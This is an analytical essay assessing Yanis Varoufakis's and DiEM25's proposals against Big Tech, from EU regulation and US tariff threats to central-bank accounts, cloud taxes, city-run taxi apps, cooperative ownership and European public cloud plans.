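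Varoufakis does not explain how altered minds stop a regulator. Presumably regulators need the support of voters, and platforms influence what voters think. Zingales cites 2015 research by Epstein and Robertson, which found that the order of search results can have large effects on undecided voters. Yet the EU adopted the DMA in 2022, when Europeans had been using Facebook for well over a decade. And if the platforms' influence stops people from supporting a law on app stores, those people are hardly going to support Varoufakis's alternative, collective ownership of the platforms.

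European law also deals with steering directly. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling the user. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm. Under the DMA, gatekeepers need a user's permission to combine personal data across their services, and a significant share of users have refused, according to the Commission's review. These rules are modest, since users have to find the feed without profiling and choose it. But the users who refuse Meta or Google when asked do not seem to have lost control of their minds, even if Varoufakis calls them cloud serfs.

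Enforcement is the harder problem. Doctorow says that Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, achieved too little because Facebook and Google based themselves in Ireland, where the regulator "never gets out of bed". That is an exaggeration, because the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but it had not wanted to impose a fine and did so only after the other European regulators overruled it.

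### Fines and tariffs

The DMA has a similar weakness. In May 2025, the economist Cristina Caffarra told a Brussels conference that European cases against Big Tech had "achieved absolutely nothing" and were too slow to matter (Brussels Signal, 2025). Her judgment would be too harsh now, since iPhone owners in the EU can install apps from competing app stores, and hotels can offer lower prices on their own websites than on Booking.com. But in *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers about the review's findings, the European Commission acknowledges complaints that gatekeepers try to sidestep their obligations.

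The fines have been small. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could point users to cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million over the choice it gave users about their data. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million, roughly one day of its parent company's revenue. Of that, €460 million was for favouring its own services in search results. Google had already begun testing changes to those results, and the Commission indicated that further penalties were unlikely.

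The Commission can move faster. In June 2026 it gave Meta five working days to let competing AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp free of charge, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The Commission issued the order under ordinary antitrust law, about six months after opening its investigation. It was the first such emergency order since 2019, and Meta said it would appeal. The order shows that at least some of the delay in other cases is a choice.

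American pressure makes that choice harder. In February 2025 Donald Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. That August, a joint statement left most European exports facing a 15 per cent American tariff. In it, the EU promised not to charge internet companies for the traffic they send over European networks, but kept the DMA and the Digital Services Act. Two weeks later it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a trade investigation.

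Trump's threats grew in 2026. In June, Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported that he had threatened 100 per cent tariffs on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services. He threatened the same tariff on wine from France, which has had a 3 per cent digital services tax since 2019. The day after Google's July fine, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced an investigation, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). The investigation falls under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets Washington impose tariffs on countries whose policies it considers unfair to American business.

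*特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, an article by Feng Difan (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a trade consultant's warning that when Brussels regulates a technology company, American retaliation can fall on European exporters that have nothing to do with technology. A French winegrower could lose American customers because of a dispute about Google's search results, and would have good reason to ask Paris and Brussels to back down.

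Zingales had expected regulation to be easier outside the United States because foreign politicians have no national champion to protect. He quotes the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson, who wrote in 2022 that Europe had become "a digital colony". Zingales foresaw that Washington would defend its companies and hoped other countries would outnumber it in an international organisation, but Washington can impose tariffs without their votes.

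So far the EU has refused to give up its existing digital laws but has been more willing to promise not to make new ones. In July, Brussels insisted that its digital legislation was "not up for negotiation" (Gaveas, 2026, *Κομισιόν*, HuffPost Greece). The Commission's review does not connect its decision on social networks to the tariffs. This record gives little support to Varoufakis's claim that Big Tech cannot be regulated. It better supports the narrower claim that Europe enforces its rules slowly and cautiously while Washington threatens to retaliate if it does more.

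The column omits a better argument for his pessimism. Although the DMA can force Google to treat hotels fairly, it cannot stop Washington from cutting off an American company's European customers, as it did with Anthropic's. Since November 2025 the Commission has been investigating whether to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud computing services under the law. Doing so could make it easier for a ministry to leave them, but the ministry would still need a good enough European alternative.

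## What Varoufakis and DiEM25 would build instead

Varoufakis wants the European alternative to be publicly owned. He told an audience in Canberra in March 2024 that Australian companies could not compete with American and Chinese cloudalists, so the government should build "public cloud capital", much as it had once created a national broadcaster. He would start with money, by giving every resident an account at the central bank. Residents would need only a tax number and a PIN, pay no fees and earn the central bank's overnight interest rate.

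### An account at the central bank

The idea goes back to the Greek debt crisis. In a podcast interview, The Blockchain Socialist's *Yanis Varoufakis on blockchain, the digital euro and being a class traitor* (2026), Varoufakis said he had helped design digital wallets for all Greek residents before he became finance minister. The state could have used them to pay pensions if the European Central Bank (ECB) shut the country's banks.

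*A Trust Fund for Everyone* (Varoufakis, 2025) describes a version for Europe. People would download an app from the ECB, use it for free payments and earn the interest rate the ECB pays banks. The ECB would also use the app to give everyone a "personal dividend", a large sum that Varoufakis says requires no new taxes or public debt.

Varoufakis bases the dividend on an argument about how banks create money. By his account, a bank turns $3 of new deposits into a $100 loan. If a customer moves $3 to the central bank's app, the bank can no longer make the loan, and the economy loses $97. The central bank could then create $97 and share it out without increasing the money supply. He says the US Treasury expects $6.6 trillion of bank deposits to move into stablecoins, private digital tokens that track the dollar. By the same reasoning, if that sum moved to public accounts, the Federal Reserve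 could give away $213 trillion, or more than $600,000 for every American.

This cannot be right, because Americans hold only about $22 trillion in cash and bank deposits. The mistake is applying the $3 figure, which describes the reserves banks keep at the central bank, to the ordinary deposits people would be moving. Someone who transfers €1,000 to an ECB account still has €1,000. Her bank has €1,000 less in reserves and may lend less as a result. That could shrink the money supply, but not by more than the existing total.

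In his book, Varoufakis had described the process correctly. Savings would move from the banks' ledgers to the central bank's, and the central bank would create the dividend separately, no faster than it had created money since 2008. That allows only a much smaller dividend, which still has to be paid for. If the ECB gave €1,000 to each of the euro zone's roughly 350 million people and paid 2 per cent interest on the money, the interest would cost €7 billion a year, taken from central-bank profits that otherwise go to governments.

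The free payments matter more than the dividend for reducing Europe's dependence. The ECB is already preparing a public means of payment, the digital euro. BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle as EU seeks to break free* (2026) quotes the draft law, which would "reduce overreliance on non-European providers", chiefly American card companies. An account of this kind could have helped International Criminal Court judges when American sanctions cut off their electronic payments.

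The European Parliament and the member states began negotiating the final law in July 2026, and Brussels has promised to finish by the end of the year, according to Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) reports that a pilot with 36 payment companies will start in the second half of 2027. The public could get the digital euro in 2029. Apart from the free payments, it has little in common with Varoufakis's account:

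| | Varoufakis's account | Digital euro in the draft law |
|---|---|---|
| Who deals with customers | The ECB | Banks and other payment companies |
| Basic payments | Free | Free for users; shops pay capped fees |
| Interest | The rate the ECB pays banks | None |
| Limit on savings | None | A cap, still to be set |
| Personal dividend | Yes | No |

Freshfields' *Europe’s digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (2026), a law firm's summary, says both sides want the cap to stop people from saving in digital euros and to protect financial stability. If savers could move everything to the ECB, banks might lose the deposits that help fund their loans. Varoufakis wants people to leave the banks, so he told the podcast that the digital euro "is being created to fail". Positive Money, which campaigns for monetary reform, also hopes the cap will eventually go.

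Varoufakis is right that a capped account without interest poses little threat to the banks. But people can buy groceries with a small balance, and most businesses would have to accept the digital euro under the Parliament committee's text. *Establishment of the digital euro* (European Parliament, 2026) summarises that text. The requirement would remove the usual obstacle to a new payment system, which is that shops and customers each wait for the other to adopt it. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the central banks expect the system to cost €1.3 billion to develop and €320 million a year to run, or about €1 a year per resident. The modest version would therefore do much of what Europe needs, although most people would still open it on a phone that runs Apple's or Google's software.

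### Taxing the cloud

Varoufakis has proposed two different "cloud taxes". According to the Australia Institute's report of his Sydney talk, he proposed a 5 per cent tax on every Amazon transaction and every payment to Facebook for promotion. He would tax revenue because, he said, the companies "never have profits". But Meta made a profit of more than $60 billion in 2024. A better reason to tax revenue is that companies can move profits to low-tax countries more easily than customers.

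*Former Valve economist thinks Apple, Google, other platforms, should pay 'cloud tax'* (Carter, 2024) reports that a few months later Varoufakis suggested the companies put 30 per cent of their shares into a public fund, which would pay everyone a basic income. The book contains another 5 per cent tax, but this one applies to every company's revenue and replaces income and sales taxes in an imagined future economy.

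On a €100 espresso machine, the Sydney tax would come to €5. If Amazon paid it out of the €25 that comes closest to cloud rent, it would lose a fifth of that rent. But Amazon could pass the tax on to sellers, as it did when France introduced its digital tax and Amazon raised French sellers' fees by the same 3 per cent. The maker in Milan might then end up paying the tax on Amazon's rent as well as the rent itself.

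The share fund would avoid that problem, but the EU has no obvious way to make an American company hand over 30 per cent of its shares. European governments could collect the revenue tax, though, if they were willing to risk the tariffs that Trump has threatened. The tax would raise money for public platforms, but it wouldn't make anybody less dependent on Amazon in the meantime.

### A taxi app that belongs to the city

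In the book, a commuter opens a municipal travel app and sees fares from several drivers' cooperatives alongside the next bus or train. The drivers and public transport staff control the algorithms. In *Yanis Varoufakis: Big Tech is Destroying Democracy and Media* (2025), an interview with Paul Buitink, Varoufakis also suggested that cities build their own alternatives to Big Tech.

Suppose a city of half a million people has 20,000 app-based taxi rides a day, with an average fare of €12. The city would need software to match drivers with passengers, maps, payments, insurance, identity checks, and staff to answer the phone when something goes wrong. Say this costs €8 million a year. If a private app takes 25 per cent, the driver keeps €9. If the city took 10 per cent instead, it could cut the fare to €11, leave the driver €9.90 and still collect just over €8 million a year.

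The network effect is easier to overcome in ride-hailing than on Facebook because it is mostly local. A passenger in Lyon does not care how many drivers an app has in Lisbon, and a driver can keep two apps open. The city could also add taxis to the transport app that residents already use, and book hospital and school journeys through it so that drivers had work from the first day.

A city app could still fail. Uber and Lyft left Austin, Texas, in 2016 in a dispute over fingerprint checks for drivers, and a local non-profit called RideAustin grew quickly in their absence. It lost much of its business after they returned a year later, and closed in 2020. A city app would have to survive the discounts that Uber can afford, and taxpayers would have to cover its losses.

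The method also works badly for Airbnb, which Varoufakis names alongside Uber in ZNetwork's *Trade unions need to move beyond trying to secure fair wages*. A tourist is unlikely to download a separate booking app for each city on her trip. Amazon would be harder still, since it connects a maker in Milan with a buyer in Munich. City platforms could keep some cloud rent at home, but mainly where buyer and seller are already in the same town.

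### One employee, one vote

Varoufakis's book proposes collective ownership of the big platforms. Every employee would receive one share that could not be sold when they joined a company, and one vote on matters from prices to strategy, so Bezos would have a single vote at Amazon. Savers could lend to companies but not own them. Varoufakis expects employees to choose to break up conglomerates, because collective decisions become unwieldy above about 500 people.

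Amazon would have to split into more than 2,000 companies to reach that size, and the one running the search page would still decide which espresso machines people saw. Varoufakis concedes that cloud capital would be as powerful as before. He therefore adds juries of randomly chosen citizens, who would grade companies and could trigger an inquiry that might end in a company losing its registration. He would also replace advertising with small payments. Users would pay for each app, partly out of their central-bank dividend, and developers would pay users for their data.

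This arrangement fits his own theory poorly. If unpaid users make most of cloud capital, they have the best claim to own it, but in the book, employees get the votes. It would do even less for Europe, because most Amazon and Meta employees are in the United States and Americans could still outvote Europeans on what Europeans see.

It is also unclear how existing shareholders would lose their shares. Varoufakis imagines warehouse workers and customers boycotting Amazon for one day and cutting that day's revenue by 10 per cent. Based on 2025 sales, Amazon would lose about $190 million, less than 0.03 per cent of the year's total. That might frighten investors if they expected many more boycotts, but hardly enough to make them give away their shares.

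### DiEM25's commons

DiEM25 had published a more conventional programme in May 2019, a green paper called *Technological Sovereignty*, which it says its members produced by pooling their knowledge. The paper proposes three transformations. The first is a "digital commonwealth" in which the public shares data as a commons, "data unions" represent people collectively, and cooperatives run platforms. Second, Europe would weaken or abolish intellectual property monopolies so that the public shares in the benefits of research it has paid for. Third, citizens would get a say in which technologies receive funding.

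Members would own the cooperatives, and taxpayers would keep funding much of the research. If a public university developed software for reading medical scans, DiEM25's approach would let a small company in Porto use it without buying a licence from the patent holder. But Amazon could use it too, and it already makes a good deal of money by running free software on its servers. A commons would lower the cost of starting a European competitor, but it wouldn't provide customers or data centres.

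The paper also calls for mandatory interoperability and stronger antitrust law, which was more realistic than dismissing both, as Varoufakis did in a column four years later.

In *What seems missing from DiEM25's Democratisation of Technology and Innovation*, the Italian technology writer Marco Fioretti (2019) argued that DiEM25's paper served people who were already comfortable. The three imaginary people whose lives it would improve were a freelance writer and part-time chef in Berlin, a biological engineer in Paris with a doctorate and a young software developer in Estonia. None had children or elderly relatives to look after. Fioretti asked where the disabled, the working poor and people who had lost their jobs to technology were.

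The criticism applies more to the examples than to the policies. A delivery rider whose app cuts her pay without explanation has more to gain from open algorithms than the engineer does. Fioretti makes a stronger point about digital rights. Under the paper's proposal, an algorithm would be discriminatory if it consistently gave worse service to people from historically marginalised backgrounds. Fioretti would instead extend existing discrimination law to algorithms, which would protect everyone and leave courts with fewer overlapping rights to sort out.

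Some of these ideas have lasted. MeRA25, DiEM25's Greek party, campaigned in 2023 for a public payment system with accounts based on tax numbers, but lost all its seats in parliament. Varoufakis still calls for digital commons in DiEM25's *Yanis Varoufakis on technofeudalism, digital democracy, and resisting the cloud lords*. DiEM25's parties also won no seats in the 2024 European elections, so they have little power to put these ideas into practice.

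### Public servers or private ones

None of these proposals deals directly with the servers that European governments rent from American companies. Cecilia Rikap, the French economist Cédric Durand and three co-authors do so in *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), which calls for public institutions to lead the building of a whole "stack", the layers of technology from data centres up to search engines and AI models. Governments would be the first customers, moving their own contracts to it. *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty*, a brief from the centre-left think tank FEPS, also calls for democratic public institutions to govern such a system and put people and the environment ahead of private profit.

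Rikap told Giussani that loud billionaires like Elon Musk can distract people from the sources of corporate power. Her book focuses on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which hold most of Europe's cloud market. Her plan therefore addresses Europe's exposure to Washington better than a tax on sellers' fees or a taxi app would.

The European Commission published its own plan, the Tech Sovereignty Package, in June 2026. Europe imports more than 80 per cent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026). The Commission proposes one law on chips and another on cloud computing and AI. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes the four levels of protection that the cloud law would set for public bodies' computing. The lowest would require servers in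 the EU, so an Amazon-owned data centre in Frankfurt could presumably qualify. The law would require European ownership and control only from the third level up.

Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €120 billion more for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for cloud computing and AI, and €2 billion over seven years for open-source software. Most of this is investment the Commission hopes to attract. Even if all the data-centre money arrives, it will come to about €20 billion a year for the whole EU, whereas Amazon alone spent well over $100 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025.

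Vanja Carlsson argues in Jacobin's *Tech Companies Can’t Build Public Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that public institutions may gain little real autonomy because the plan relies on private capital. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, show how this can happen when Nvidia buys the AI platform Hugging Face and the translation company DeepL becomes a partner of Amazon's cloud business. If Brussels subsidises a start-up that spends half its money on Amazon's servers, half the subsidy goes to Amazon. European ownership would help with some of this, but a private European owner can sell the company later. A public body is harder to buy, though a future government could privatise it.

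Public ownership does not make a data centre cheaper, however. Brussels Signal's *EU digital sovereignty is a grand delusion in a sharper suit* (2026) says that laws and funding programmes cannot create technological power, and calls ASML a better European model because it grew out of decades of engineering and patient investment. But ASML also received Dutch and European public money in its early years, which weakens the example. Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026), in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty*, raise the more difficult problem that Europe could spend heavily on copying today's American clouds and find that the important technology had moved on.

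That is a good argument against replacing everything, but a weaker one against replacing systems a country could not do without for a week, such as payments, courts and hospital records. For these, being reliable matters more than being the best in the world. Buying European for those systems and American for the rest would cost far less than a complete public stack, and would still leave Washington much less to threaten.

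### A Union he might dissolve

Varoufakis wants public investment across the continent, but he told his Canberra audience that the fiscal and political union it requires was "further away from the horizon than ever". In the 2025 interview with Buitink, he said he would like to turn the EU into a federation but that it might be time to dismantle it. He and Buitink also discussed why Greece should leave the euro.

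Some of his proposals depend on the EU less than others. A city can launch a taxi app by itself. A national government can tax digital revenue, as France does, though one country is an easier target for American tariffs than 27. A few willing governments could also finance data centres for a public cloud without waiting for a federal Europe. France and Germany set up Airbus in 1970 with public support, and Spain and Britain joined later, all without a European treasury.

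The central-bank account is more difficult because it would put people's savings in the hands of the ECB, which Varoufakis blames for shutting Greece's banks in 2015. In the book, he would make central banks answer to a jury of randomly selected citizens and experts. The EU's treaties forbid the ECB to take instructions from anyone, and every member state would have to agree to change them. If the Union broke up instead, Greece could have a central bank that answered to Greek citizens, but its payment app would probably stop working at the border, so Greeks visiting Italy would have to use Visa again.
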